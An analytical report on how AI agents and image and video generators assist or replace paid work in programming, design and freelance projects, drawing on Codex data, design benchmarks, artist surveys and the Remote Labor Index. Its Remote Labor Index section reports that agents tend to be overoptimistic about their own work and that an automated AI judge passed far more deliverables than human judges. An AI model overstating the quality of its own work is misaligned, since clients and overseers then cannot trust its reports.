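So the model can broadly separate easy problems from hard ones. But Codeforces problems are self-contained puzzles, and the model could rank them well without being able to distinguish a six-hour job from a ten-hour one. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the thresholds as directional rather than exact.

More importantly, the figures count requests whether or not they succeed. Someone who asks for a complete accounting system and gets something useless counts the same as someone who gets a working one. One such request in a month puts a user in the 25.6%. The rise is good evidence that people have become willing to try handing over a day's work, and they would probably stop if it never worked, but the data don't measure how often it does.

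Running several agents at once is still unusual outside OpenAI. In the week before June 11, about two-thirds of individual and business users never had two Codex agents working at the same time. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point. The median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours a day, while the heaviest 1% of users at the company logged about 71 hours of agent time in a day. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of the tool and know it well, so other companies may take a long time to work this way, or may never do so.

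### Substitution and assistance by kind of work

The evidence that agents have replaced paid work is much thinner than the evidence that they can do the tasks.

Agents write a great many small fixes. Amplifying, which tracks agents' activity on GitHub, counts 5.1 million public pull requests of all kinds from Codex's cloud service, but cautions that a merged change is not necessarily correct. Bun has automated most of the work of fixing one type of bug. A fuzz tester runs around the clock and sends the bugs it finds to Claude, which writes a fix and a demonstration of the bug, and a person reviews both. This process had produced about 15 pull requests by July 2026. It is clearly assistance, since a person still decides which changes to accept. It seems likely that agents also replace some paid work, because companies pay programmers to fix bugs, but a count of pull requests can't show whether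 companies now pay for fewer hours.

Codex users also delegate testing, which is again evidence of agents assisting people with their work. The three large projects provide little evidence about whether agents can replace the people who write tests, because all three used existing tests. The library proofs neither replaced nor assisted anyone in an existing job, since hardly anyone was paying experts to verify image decoders and file parsers.

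Translation between programming languages offers the strongest evidence of what agents can do, but the Bun and Copilot rewrites don't show agents replacing paid work. Sumner says that the Bun team would never have spent a year on a rewrite by hand, and Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Agents did almost all the writing in the Bun port, but they didn't take work from programmers, because nobody would have been hired to do it. The same ability could replace a lot of paid work at a bank that has to move an old program because nobody can maintain it any longer, since the bank would otherwise have had to pay programmers for the translation.

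An agent's errors matter less in prototypes, because a demo only needs to work well enough to show an idea, and whoever asked for it can judge it by trying it. This should make it easier for agents to replace programmers on this work. The Codex data include requests for demos, dashboards and internal tools, so people do delegate them, but the data can't be used to tell which ones a programmer would otherwise have built.

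The most ambitious example of new features is a product that OpenAI started in August 2025 from an empty repository. Over five months, a team that grew from three engineers to seven had Codex write about a million lines of code and wrote none by hand. OpenAI estimated that this took a tenth of the time that coding manually would have, according to *Harness Engineering* (ericfode, 2026), a summary of the company's account. AI completely replaced the engineers in writing code, but it assisted them in the job as a whole. They spent their time specifying what they wanted and building ways for Codex to check its work. It is unknown whether OpenAI would otherwise have hired more people for the product, but Chen and Stratton's finding that faster coding has not fully turned into fewer staff is a reason not to assume so.

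Documented cases show agents only assisting with architecture, the overall structure of a program. Sumner decided to translate Bun all at once and keep its original design. Claude did some design work within those limits, such as deciding where code should go so that Bun could be split into about 100 components without circular dependencies. But a port inherits most of its structure from the original, so it is a poor test of whether an agent could have designed the program.

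Operations covers releasing software, configuring the machines it runs on and finding out why it has broken. In most seniority groups at companies outside OpenAI, it accounts for the largest share of Codex's output. The category includes both routine jobs, such as tidying up a repository, and investigating outages, so a large share doesn't mean that companies leave agents in charge of live systems. The evidence suggests that agents assist with operations work, but it doesn't show that they replace the people who do it.

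### Were these projects unusually easy to check?

In all three large projects, a computer could at least partly check whether the work had succeeded. Bun had its tests, Copilot had a working original and the libraries had a proof checker. A lot of programming can't be checked this way. If the shop owner wants a booking page that older customers will find easy to use, there is no earlier version to match, and no test suite can determine whether they find it easy. SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark built from real bug reports, is also biased towards checkable work, because it grades answers with tests. The companies also chose which projects to publicise, and they sell the tools they used.

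I think this objection is largely right about these projects, though "easy to check" is not the same as "easy".

 

The Bun agents still had to work through thousands of errors, and Willison called the port "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". More than a million checks failed to catch 19 faults.

Engineers can build checks where none exist, which is the best reply to the objection. OpenAI's million-line product had no original to copy. As Codex produced more code, human testing became the bottleneck, according to BestHub's *Can AI Agents Build a Million‑Line Codebase in One‑Fifth the Time?*. The team then gave the agents access to the running application, including screenshots, logs and performance measurements. An agent could reproduce a bug, repair it and confirm the fix, or work towards a target such as starting the service within 800 milliseconds. Single runs often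 lasted more than six hours.

This shows that, with effort, a shortage of tests can be fixed and new software can be made nearly as easy to check as a port. But an agent can test whether software meets an 800-millisecond limit only after someone has decided that 800 milliseconds is fast enough. The ports required few such decisions because most had already been made for the old program. The Bun port is therefore weak evidence that an agent could replace a programmer who spends most of the week working out what customers need.

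## Design, illustration and video tasks that generators complete

Design work mostly lacks the automatic checks that helped agents translate Bun, because software can't test whether a poster suits a jazz festival. But a buyer can judge many pictures at a glance. How much of the work AI can take over also depends on what the buyer needs. A café owner posting about today's lunch needs only a picture, while a packaging company needs a file that its printer can use and its designers can still edit next year.

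### Pixels and editable files

An image generator makes a picture from a description, sometimes with reference pictures, and a video generator does this for every frame of a clip. People make more than 3 billion images a week with ChatGPT and OpenAI's image models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Most of these can't have replaced paid work, because people weren't commissioning billions of pictures a week before.

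Generators handle light, texture and drawing style well, but they produce images with a single layer. The headline on a generated poster is made of pixels rather than editable text, so a designer who wants to correct the date in it has to paint over it or ask for a new version. Images 2.5 can leave the background transparent, which lets a designer place a generated bicycle on top of another picture, but the bicycle itself is still a single layer.

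An agent can instead write code or operate a design program, which gives the buyer an editable file. A logo drawn in SVG, a common vector format, is stored as a description of shapes, such as a blue circle with a set size and position, so it stays sharp at any size. For a poster, the agent would store the headline as text in a named font, so the buyer could correct the date by retyping it. An agent can also write a web page, or build a 3D model by writing a script for a modelling program.

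Anthropic's *Claude Design* describes a current product in which Claude builds a first version of a prototype, slide deck or web page. The user can then retype the text, drag elements around and export the result to PowerPoint, PDF or HTML. A research system can also produce layered Photoshop files. *PSDesigner* (2026) compared it with other automatic design methods, most of which made attractive designs but only as flat images.

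Code works much better for type and simple shapes than for a watercolour of a fox, which would take thousands of irregular shapes to describe. An agent can instead place a generated picture in an editable layout. The client can then change the words and move the fox, but can't easily change its expression without using the generator again.

*Graphic-Design-Bench* (Deganutti, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed test of these skills, evaluated models available in early 2026 on 49 tasks based on real design templates. It generally counted a task as mostly solved if the best model scored above 95%, and unsolved if it scored below 80%. These thresholds are high because even an error of a few pixels usually means that someone has to correct the file by hand. The models mostly solved two tasks, partly solved 25 and left 22 unsolved. They converted pictures to SVG fairly well, but tended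 to draw only a schematic version when given just a written description. The results are already somewhat out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better. Many of the tasks involve analysing a finished design, such as naming its fonts, which clients rarely pay for on its own.

### Limits of current models

In early 2026, generators often changed parts of a picture that users hadn't asked them to change. In one example from *Agent Banana* (2026), Google's Nano Banana Pro distorted a sofa cushion while editing something else. *Banana100* (2026) found that the same model's pictures began to deteriorate after about five to ten edits. Newer models seem to have largely overcome these problems. OpenAI says that Images 2.5, released in September, is better at changing only what the user asks for and maintains picture quality over repeated edits. OpenAI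 gives no scores, but *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) broadly supports the claim. It tested 58 editing systems on 1,000 tasks and found that recent models are good at keeping the rest of a picture consistent.

The models are much worse at working out what an instruction implies. If a user asks to see a candle after three hours of burning, the model has to infer that the candle will be shorter and that wax will have run down it. The best system that Yang and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, succeeded on 56.6% of the tasks. It would probably do better on ordinary client requests, such as making a red jacket blue, because the researchers chose tasks that need more reasoning.

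A comic or an advertising campaign needs the same character or product in every picture. *MIEScore* (2026), which tested edits that combine several source images, found that GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Wan2.7-Image were the most dependable at preserving important features of the originals. OpenAI says that distinctive features are "more likely to carry through" in Images 2.5. That may be enough for a cartoon mascot, because fans will accept small differences, but one wrong letter on a shampoo label can make an advertisement unusable.

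Label text is one of the few parts of a generated picture that software can check automatically. To build a set of 2,002 invented products, *ProductConsistency* (2026) generated pictures of packaging, ran a text reader over them and discarded every image whose label did not exactly match the intended words. The method would work with any generator, but this one was GPT-Image-1, whose error rate is weak evidence about current models.

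Image size is no longer much of a problem on screens. Google's Nano Banana 2 can produce images from 512 pixels up to 4K in several shapes, according to Android Central's *Nano Banana 2 is now Google's default image generation model*. An image roughly 4,000 pixels long can be printed at high quality up to about 34 centimetres long. On the bicycle shop's two-metre sign, the same image would have only 20 pixels per centimetre and look soft up close. Turning a wide banner into a tall phone advertisement requires rearranging its parts. Deganutti and colleagues rated this task as partly solved, but tested it on only 13 layouts.

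Image generators are still limited by their lack of layered output. Researchers are working on recovering layers from finished images, and *DrawAI* (2026) offers a benchmark for turning flat images into editable ones. For now, a buyer who needs layers is usually better off with an agent that creates them from the start.

Agents also have an advantage in following a brand, which usually means obeying written rules about colours, typefaces, spacing and logo use. A generator can imitate a brand's general look but still break its rules by using a typeface that is only almost right. The models that Deganutti and colleagues tested would have been poor at catching this mistake, since the best of them identified only 23.7% of fonts from 167 families. Claude Design can avoid guessing by loading a company's own components and fonts. Anthropic says that it also checks its output against them and corrects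 it before the user sees the result, but this is the seller's description of its product, not a test. Anthropic also warns that brand systems transferred from the earlier version of Claude Design "aren't perfect" and may need cleaning up.

### Tasks that buyers give to AI

#### Stock-style pictures

A stock-style picture shows something generic, such as colleagues smiling in a meeting. The buyer rarely needs editable layers or a particular product shown in the picture, so an image generator can often supply everything required.

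Photographers do report losing work, although their main survey covers commissions rather than stock libraries. In January 2026, about 600 of the roughly 3,000 members of the Association of Photographers, a mostly British trade body, answered its survey on AI. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that 58% said they had lost work to it. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that this share had not changed from a year earlier, but the average loss had risen from £14,400 to £34,900.

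These figures depend on photographers knowing why a job went elsewhere, and members who had lost work had more reason to reply. Respondents also reported a 10% rise in income over the year. The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026), a press release, says income was "down by 142%", which is impossible, because 142% is the increase in the average loss. AI has probably taken some commissions, but the survey can't establish how many.

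#### Advertising variants

Advertisers need the same design in many sizes, languages and colours. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Japan. Among creatives who prepare final files, which includes producing different sizes and formats, 73.5% use AI for the task. Only 9.1% say that AI performs it, while 29.5% say AI does a substantial amount and 34.9% say it helps with some aspects. AI mostly assists with this task, even though it seems easy to automate. Klarna's lower payments to outside suppliers are better evidence that AI is replacing human work.

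#### Social media graphics

Testimony about small social media graphics is more direct. In Adobe's *How AI Is redistributing creative work* (2026), several creatives report making fewer of them because clients now generate their own instead of hiring someone. They describe clients as increasingly willing to accept "AI mid", meaning output that is acceptable rather than excellent. Adobe doesn't say how many creatives reported this, so it can't show how common the practice has become. Adobe sells Photoshop and AI image tools, so it has a commercial reason to play down lost work, which makes the admission more credible.

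#### Concept art

Concept art shows how a character, place or product might look before anyone makes the final version. The audience never sees most of it, so rough pictures are often good enough. An art director told Adobe that her team is allowed to use AI-generated people in storyboards but not in finished advertisements. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), a 3D artist says that clients sometimes supply AI images for the artist to build on. Those clients may have replaced an illustrator at the first stage while still paying an artist at the next. Neither anecdote includes a count of lost commissions.

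Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used records of what illustrators did on the art-sharing site Pixiv, rather than asking them how AI had affected them. Illustrators who drew characters from series flooded with AI images, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads by more than others did. Illustrators with more exposure to AI also began drawing from a wider range of series. This is good evidence that competition from AI changes what artists make, but it doesn't show that they lost sales, because uploads don't measure commissions.

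#### Interface prototypes

A prototype lets people click through an app or website before anyone builds it. Agents are well suited to making prototypes because they can write the buttons and screens as working code. In Anthropic's *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it*, the designer says the older method was to draw every state of every screen and connect them by hand. Colleagues in product design "picked it up immediately", so this is a case of AI assisting designers.

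Anthropic also aims the tool at founders, product managers and marketers who have no design training. Their prototypes could replace a designer's. Anthropic advertises a similar substitution when it suggests making a one-page sales document "without waiting on a design queue". These anecdotes and sales pitches come from the vendor, so they are better evidence of what it hopes people will do than of how often they do it.

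#### Logos and brand systems

Clients were still posting a good deal of graphic design work on Upwork in the first half of 2026, so AI had not ended paid design, though the postings don't separate logos from other graphics. Making a picture that looks like a logo is also only part of the job. The owner of the bicycle shop needs a vector file and a logo that isn't too similar to anyone else's.

*DOGS* (2026) tested how often generators reproduce existing trademarks. They did so most when the prompt named a brand, and much less when it only described a design. A method that removed brand names before generation kept copying low throughout. The tests used two older open models, SDXL-Lightning and FLUX.1-schnell, so the rates may not apply to current products. Leaving brand names out of the prompt is still a sensible precaution, but the owner would also need a trademark search, because a generator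 can still produce a design similar to an existing trademark.

A brand system adds rules for using the logo, colours and type together. Agents can apply these rules, but somebody has to decide what the brand should be like first.

#### Short video

Deganutti and colleagues gave two video generators ten marketing briefs and asked for a complete vertical advertisement from each. OpenAI's Sora 2 got about 79% of the text right and Google's Veo 3.1 about 69%, error rates that would require repairs before publication. Both put 80% of the elements in the right place. For a fashion announcement, Veo ignored the vertical format, while Sora followed it but made everything appear almost at once, although the brief specified a sequence. Ten briefs is a very small sample, and both generators came out in autumn 2025, so newer ones may do better.

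Adobe's survey suggests that people use AI more for parts of a video than for the whole. Among American video creators, 48.6% use it substantially for visual effects, but only 13.3% of American video professionals report using it to film footage or capture shots. Someone who needs to show a real restaurant or customer still has to film them. These figures don't show whether AI effects replaced a paid specialist or made a low-budget video look better.

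### Adobe's research and surveys of artists

Adobe concluded in June 2026 that AI was redistributing creative work rather than replacing creative workers. It based this on job postings, surveys and interviews, each of which has weaknesses.

Adobe counted about 10,500 American job postings for creative professionals in September 2025 and 11,300 in April 2026, an increase of 8%. The first count came from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, and the second from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, because Indeed had changed its policy. A change of source could easily produce a difference of 8%, so the figures don't show that demand rose. The share of postings that asked for AI skills went from 10% to 15%, but the change of source makes that comparison less reliable too.

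The survey of 1,433 creatives ran in the United States and Britain for four days in April 2026, without telling respondents that it was Adobe's. Only 606 of them were professionals, and the rest were "creators", a group that includes hobbyists. Among working creatives, 85.6% were "net-positive" about AI, yet 46.2% of the American professionals were likely to call it a threat to their profession. An illustrator can sincerely hold both views, because when a tool saves them an hour of work, their client has one less hour to pay for. A survey of working creatives also leaves out anyone who has already given up looking for creative work.

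The interviews better support the idea of redistribution. Creatives described spending less effort on first versions and more on choosing, directing and dealing with clients. They also described shorter deadlines, and one film director had to prepare pitches in two or three days. Adobe acknowledges that it has not directly measured how people's time has changed. Even if it had, employees could be doing more valuable work while freelancers lose the simple jobs.

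Surveys of artists are much more negative. Jiang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They checked portfolios or similar evidence from most respondents and recruited the rest through a professional convention and trusted artists. Of those surveyed, 54% said generative AI had reduced their income and 43% were neutral, while 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn income. Most (85%) never used generative AI in their work.

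That last figure is very different from the one in DIGIT Lab's *Four in five designers (81%) say AI dulls creativity* (2026), in which 94% of the British creatives surveyed use AI somewhere in their process. DIGIT Lab's sample also included writers and journalists, but this can't plausibly explain the whole gap, and differences in recruitment probably matter more. Jiang, who is also an illustrator, recruited through their own social network and presented the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace. The researchers warn that this could attract people with strong, negative views. Their results show that many artists believe AI has harmed them, but can't be used to estimate the share of all artists it has harmed.

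The wording of these findings also affects what they show. 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* reports that 32% of illustrators had lost work to AI, at an average cost of £9,262 each. Newswav describes nearly a third "losing commissions or having projects cancelled", which would include projects that never went ahead in any form. ZURB describes a survey of about 380 illustrators in which around 60% said AI had "affected" their work or income in the past year, which could include illustrators who gained clients tired of AI pictures.

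Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes a campaign report calling for regulation of AI, which the Association of Illustrators and four other British organisations published in January 2026. According to the report, as cited by Publishers Weekly, 37% of illustrators in the Society of Authors had lower earnings because of AI, and 26% had lost commissions. But these figures come from the society's January 2024 survey, which received 787 responses from authors of all kinds, as Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators* shows. They therefore don't measure the effect of the much better generators that came out later.

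Adobe and the artists' organisations have different interests, but they agree that some clients now use AI for work they used to commission. They disagree about how much this matters, and neither has a sample that could show who is right.

### Why "good enough" can replace better work

David Patton, chief executive of the design association D&AD, argues in its *AI & Creativity Report 2026* (2026) that AI "has raised the floor". People who could only make a bad poster can now make a passable one. A professional's poster may still be better, but buyers don't always pay for the best work they can get. They weigh how much more it is worth to them against the extra cost.

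A worse picture can be the better purchase if it is cheap enough. Suppose a café wants a picture of its soup for a post that will be up for one day. An illustrator's picture would bring in $100 of extra profit and cost $80, leaving the café $20 better off. An AI picture would be worse and bring in only $60, but it would cost $5, including the owner's time spent choosing it, leaving the café $55 better off.

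The result changes if more depends on the picture. For a national campaign, the illustrator's work might be worth $100,000 and cost $8,000. If the AI version is again worth 40% less, the company gives up $40,000 to save at most $8,000, so it should hire the illustrator. This fits Adobe's interviews, where clients make their own social media graphics but keep paying for major advertisements. Small improvements in AI can also have large effects. If the AI version were worth only 5% less, the company would lose $5,000 but could save nearly $8,000.

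But buyers care about more than quality. A picture that might infringe a trademark has to be checked, and some clients object to AI itself, so they may reject an AI picture even if nobody could tell it apart from a professional's. An illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that publishing clients strictly forbid AI while advertisers are less strict, and another artist said that most conventions ban it from the areas where artists sell their work.

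## Whole freelance projects compared with a professional's work

Clients often commission several pieces that have to fit together. An animated advertisement needs pictures and movement that match the voice recording, and an architect's floor plan has to show the same rooms as the renders, realistic pictures made from a 3D model. An AI system might draw good pictures and still fail to deliver an advertisement a client would pay for. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test agents on whole freelance projects. By July 2026 the best agent was producing acceptable work on about one project in six.

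### How the Remote Labor Index works

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for paying clients. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They also took some projects from elsewhere, then discarded any project with missing materials or with files that judges couldn't view. According to the professionals, the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects, including one of 450 hours, raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

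The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Video and animation, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture are among the largest, and there is also some game development, web development and data analysis. The index leaves out several kinds of work:

- work that depends on talking to clients or belonging to a team, such as customer service, coaching, recruiting and project management
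- work that someone has to do in person, such as local photography
- work whose results take time to appear, such as getting a website to rank higher in search results
- software that judges can't run in a web viewer, such as desktop applications and back-end code
- most legal work, because the files contain private information
- content writing, business writing and advertising copy, because AI could already do many of these projects

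The last exclusion probably makes the scores lower than they would be for all freelance work, and leaving out client contact probably makes them higher. A score of 16% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 16% of freelance work.

For each project, the agent receives the client's brief, the input files and a list of file formats the judges can open. Only the judges see the professional's deliverable. In the first round of tests, the instructions told agents not to ask questions.

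Three judges then compare the two deliverables, each taking the view of a reasonable client. Each judge rates the AI's work as falling short of the professional's, as acceptable to a client and satisfying the brief equally well, or as meeting that standard and being better overall. The majority decides. If the professional left out something minor, the judges forgive the AI for doing the same. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive either of the two higher ratings.

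Mazeika and colleagues considered scoring each project against a detailed checklist, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. An overall judgment avoids this problem, though it leaves more to the judge. Judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but almost all the early deliverables were failures, and two judges who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. A better reason to trust the early scores is that the researchers rechecked every deliverable the judges had accepted and, in a random sample of 50 projects, found none that the judges had wrongly rejected.

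The judges took 11.4 minutes on average, with a suggested maximum of 20. That was long enough to spot the glaring errors in AI work from 2025, but it may not be long enough to assess better work. For example, a judge could accept a floor plan with a wrong measurement that a builder finds weeks later.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Manus, a commercial agent, scored highest in the first round. It successfully completed six projects, or 2.5% of the set, but these accounted for only $1,720 (1.2%) of the $143,991 that the whole set had cost.

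Scores then rose slowly for eight months. In June 2026, the record was 4.17%, and Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a head of research at Scale AI, did not expect agents to improve quickly, according to 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had nearly quadrupled the record.

The rates below come from the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the numbers of projects follow from them.

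| Agent | Score published | Automation rate | Projects accepted, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

Clark and others gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, the first figure the developers published. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that judges could evaluate only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Thirty-five successes out of 218 would give 16.1%, and Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all 22 missing projects. Later in July, both developers gave the score as 15.8%, which matches 38 successes out of 240. The most likely explanation is that judges evaluated the missing projects and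 accepted three of them.

With only 240 projects, small differences between agents could easily be luck, such as the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5's lead is probably real, but if the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 21%.

#### Better tools and bigger budgets

The developers also tested the newer models under much better conditions. In the first round, an attempt cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30. Brand and Burnham, writing for the research group Epoch AI, report that the agents also had a one-hour limit and lacked much of the software they needed. They suspect that these conditions made the models look less capable than they were. But better conditions alone were clearly not enough, because Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the developers had improved the software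 and extended the time limit.

By July the test conditions had improved again. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours per project. Claude models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI models in Codex CLI, with an added tool that let them see the screen, click and type. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run.

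The developers also added a worker-critic loop because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. One agent does the project, and a second opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the work until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. The developers say the loop improves the results, but don't say by how much.

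There is no published score for an older model under the July conditions, so it's unclear how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models. The July models are easier to compare with each other because they worked under similar conditions. Fable 5 had a larger budget than Opus 4.8, but this probably gave it little unfair advantage, since the extra money mostly made up for Fable 5's higher price.

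Because about five out of six attempts by Fable 5 fail, an attempt that costs less than a freelancer does not necessarily save money. If every attempt cost $100, each acceptable deliverable would cost about $630, roughly what professionals charged for an average project. The developers published the spending limits rather than the average cost, so the real figure could be much lower.

#### Models released since July

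The developers don't seem to have published scores for the models that came out in the autumn, which would probably do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Operating design software is one of the index's main requirements. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra took first place in a test of building interactive 3D scenes, with 1,318 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 1,271, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Human graders rate the scenes, but the points don't show how many a client would have accepted.

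### A ring, an advertisement and a floor plan

The Center for AI Safety published Fable 5's deliverables for three projects. Human judges would not have accepted any of the deliverables as finished work, though each was better than the other models' attempts or at least clearly better than older work.

In the first project, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) instead of the original rectangular emerald cut. The agent had to deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looked good at first glance, but the prongs that hold the stone had a crude, rounded shape. The prongs matter because the client is paying for a design that a jeweller can make.

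The second project was a 60-second animated advertisement for Skyline Tree Services. The agent received only a voice recording and had to make an animation for it that explained how the company cares for trees and why viewers should trust it. Newer models produced smoother movement that matched the voice better. The Center for AI Safety doesn't identify the fault that ruled out Fable 5's version, but an advertisement meant to build trust can fail by looking amateurish, even if it includes every scene in the brief.

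The third project began with a scanned property plan, photographs and some measurements. The client wanted an accurate floor plan, six furniture layouts, three bathroom designs with at least three realistic views of each, and separate plans for lighting, electrical equipment, floor finishes and the toilet. The freelancer reported spending 22 hours on the project. Fable 5 drew the most accurate plan and the most detailed 3D model of the three agents. Again, the developers don't say exactly what was wrong, but a project like this leaves many chances to omit a drawing or get a dimension wrong. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive bathroom picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

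These deliverables might still be useful. A jeweller could correct the prongs on Fable 5's model and perhaps finish sooner than if they started from scratch. The automation rate counts such deliverables as failures because it measures whether AI can replace the professional on the whole project rather than assist with it.

#### How earlier agents failed

The agents of 2025 often failed in more obvious ways. Mazeika and colleagues grouped the judges' written comments from about 400 evaluations and found four main problems. Some deliverables had more than one, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

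| Problem | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | A childlike drawing made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

Many of these failures happened because the agents couldn't check their own work properly. An agent that can't watch its video won't notice that the video stops after eight seconds. This limitation was particularly harmful in architecture, games and web development, where checking means moving around a model or trying out a page. The worker-critic loop addresses this problem.

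The early successes came mostly from projects with fewer parts or from skills that models already had. Manus made two acceptable Halloween advertisements for Facebook from a client's recipe pictures. Other agents separated a singer's voice from the music, made sound effects for a retro video game, or wrote code for an interactive chart. In June 2026, 商傳媒 reported Sehwag's view that agents still struggled to understand the brief, finish every part and combine the parts coherently. Fable 5's ring suggests a further problem, because the agent understood what the client wanted and delivered all of it but didn't design one important detail well enough.

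### Why an automated judge was too generous

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an agent to do it. This agent opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The developers adjusted its strictness until its results for four earlier models matched the human judges' combined rate of 3.3%. They then tested it on two models they had not used for this adjustment.

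| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge gave Opus 4.8 more than twice the score it received from human evaluators, and GPT-5.5 nearly three times. By the judge's scores, success had risen more than fivefold since the earlier models, while by the human scores it had slightly more than doubled. The judge's ranking of the models was still close to the human one, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. The developers therefore consider it useful for tracking which models are improving, but not for measuring how often a client would accept the models' work.

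The developers blame the judge's trouble using professional software. An AI judge has much the same weaknesses as the agents whose work it is judging. To notice that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture didn't come from its 3D model, a judge has to open the model and look at its shape. An AI judge that can't do this reliably will accept the picture.

The way the developers calibrated the judge probably made this worse. The four earlier models made many obvious mistakes, so even a fairly lenient judge could reject nearly all their work. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, so their deliverables can pass a threshold chosen for the older work while still having faults that a professional would find. If this is right, recalibrating the judge on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would help only until the next models stopped making the mistakes it could detect.

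This also limits the worker-critic loop. A critic can catch a video that stops too early, but it won't flag flaws in a 3D model it can't inspect.

### Longer projects were not harder for AI

When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long they had taken a professional, AI's success rate stayed level or rose slightly as the projects got longer. On programming tasks, by contrast, AI tends to do well on short tasks and fail on long ones, which is why researchers sometimes describe a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it can complete.

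The time a project takes a person is a poor measure of how hard it is for AI, because people and AI are slow at different things. A skilled musician can write down a tune quickly, but the models couldn't reliably transcribe music at all. They also struggled to playtest games that run in real time. Yet they could finish some digital art and coding tasks in minutes that would take a person hours. Brand and Burnham concluded from the ten public projects that multimedia work takes people a long time largely because it involves many fiddly details. An agent that can write a script to place 200 objects doesn't need 200 times as long as it would to place one.

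The evidence is not strong enough to rule out a modest effect of project length. GPT-5.5 had only 15 successes to divide among the groups, and the working times are the freelancers' own estimates, which are missing for 16% of projects. But the evidence does show that the hours on a freelancer's quote are a poor guide to which jobs to give AI, since it may fail at a two-hour job and complete a twenty-hour one.

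### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

AI scores much higher on GDPval, the OpenAI benchmark that also compares AI's work with a professional's. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in 71% of comparisons at its highest reasoning setting, but scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at a medium setting. The difference in settings can't plausibly explain a gap this large, so most of it must come from differences between the benchmarks.

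*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, on their own work. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager prepares a quote for medical equipment from a spreadsheet of prices. In another, a private investigator combines two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

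The most important difference between the two benchmarks is probably the type of work. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, and the results are usually text, spreadsheets, slides and PDFs, which language models are good at producing. The Remote Labor Index mostly requires video, sound, drawings and 3D models, and it leaves out the main writing categories because AI could already do much of that work. Given how little the two kinds of work overlap, it's not surprising that AI scores many times higher on GDPval.

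The projects in the index are also larger, at 29 hours on average, and they often need many separate files. Length alone doesn't seem to make them harder for AI, but every additional file gives the agent another chance to leave something out or contradict itself. An insurance report with a weak paragraph can still be the better report, but a set of five product videos with one missing doesn't fulfill the client's order.

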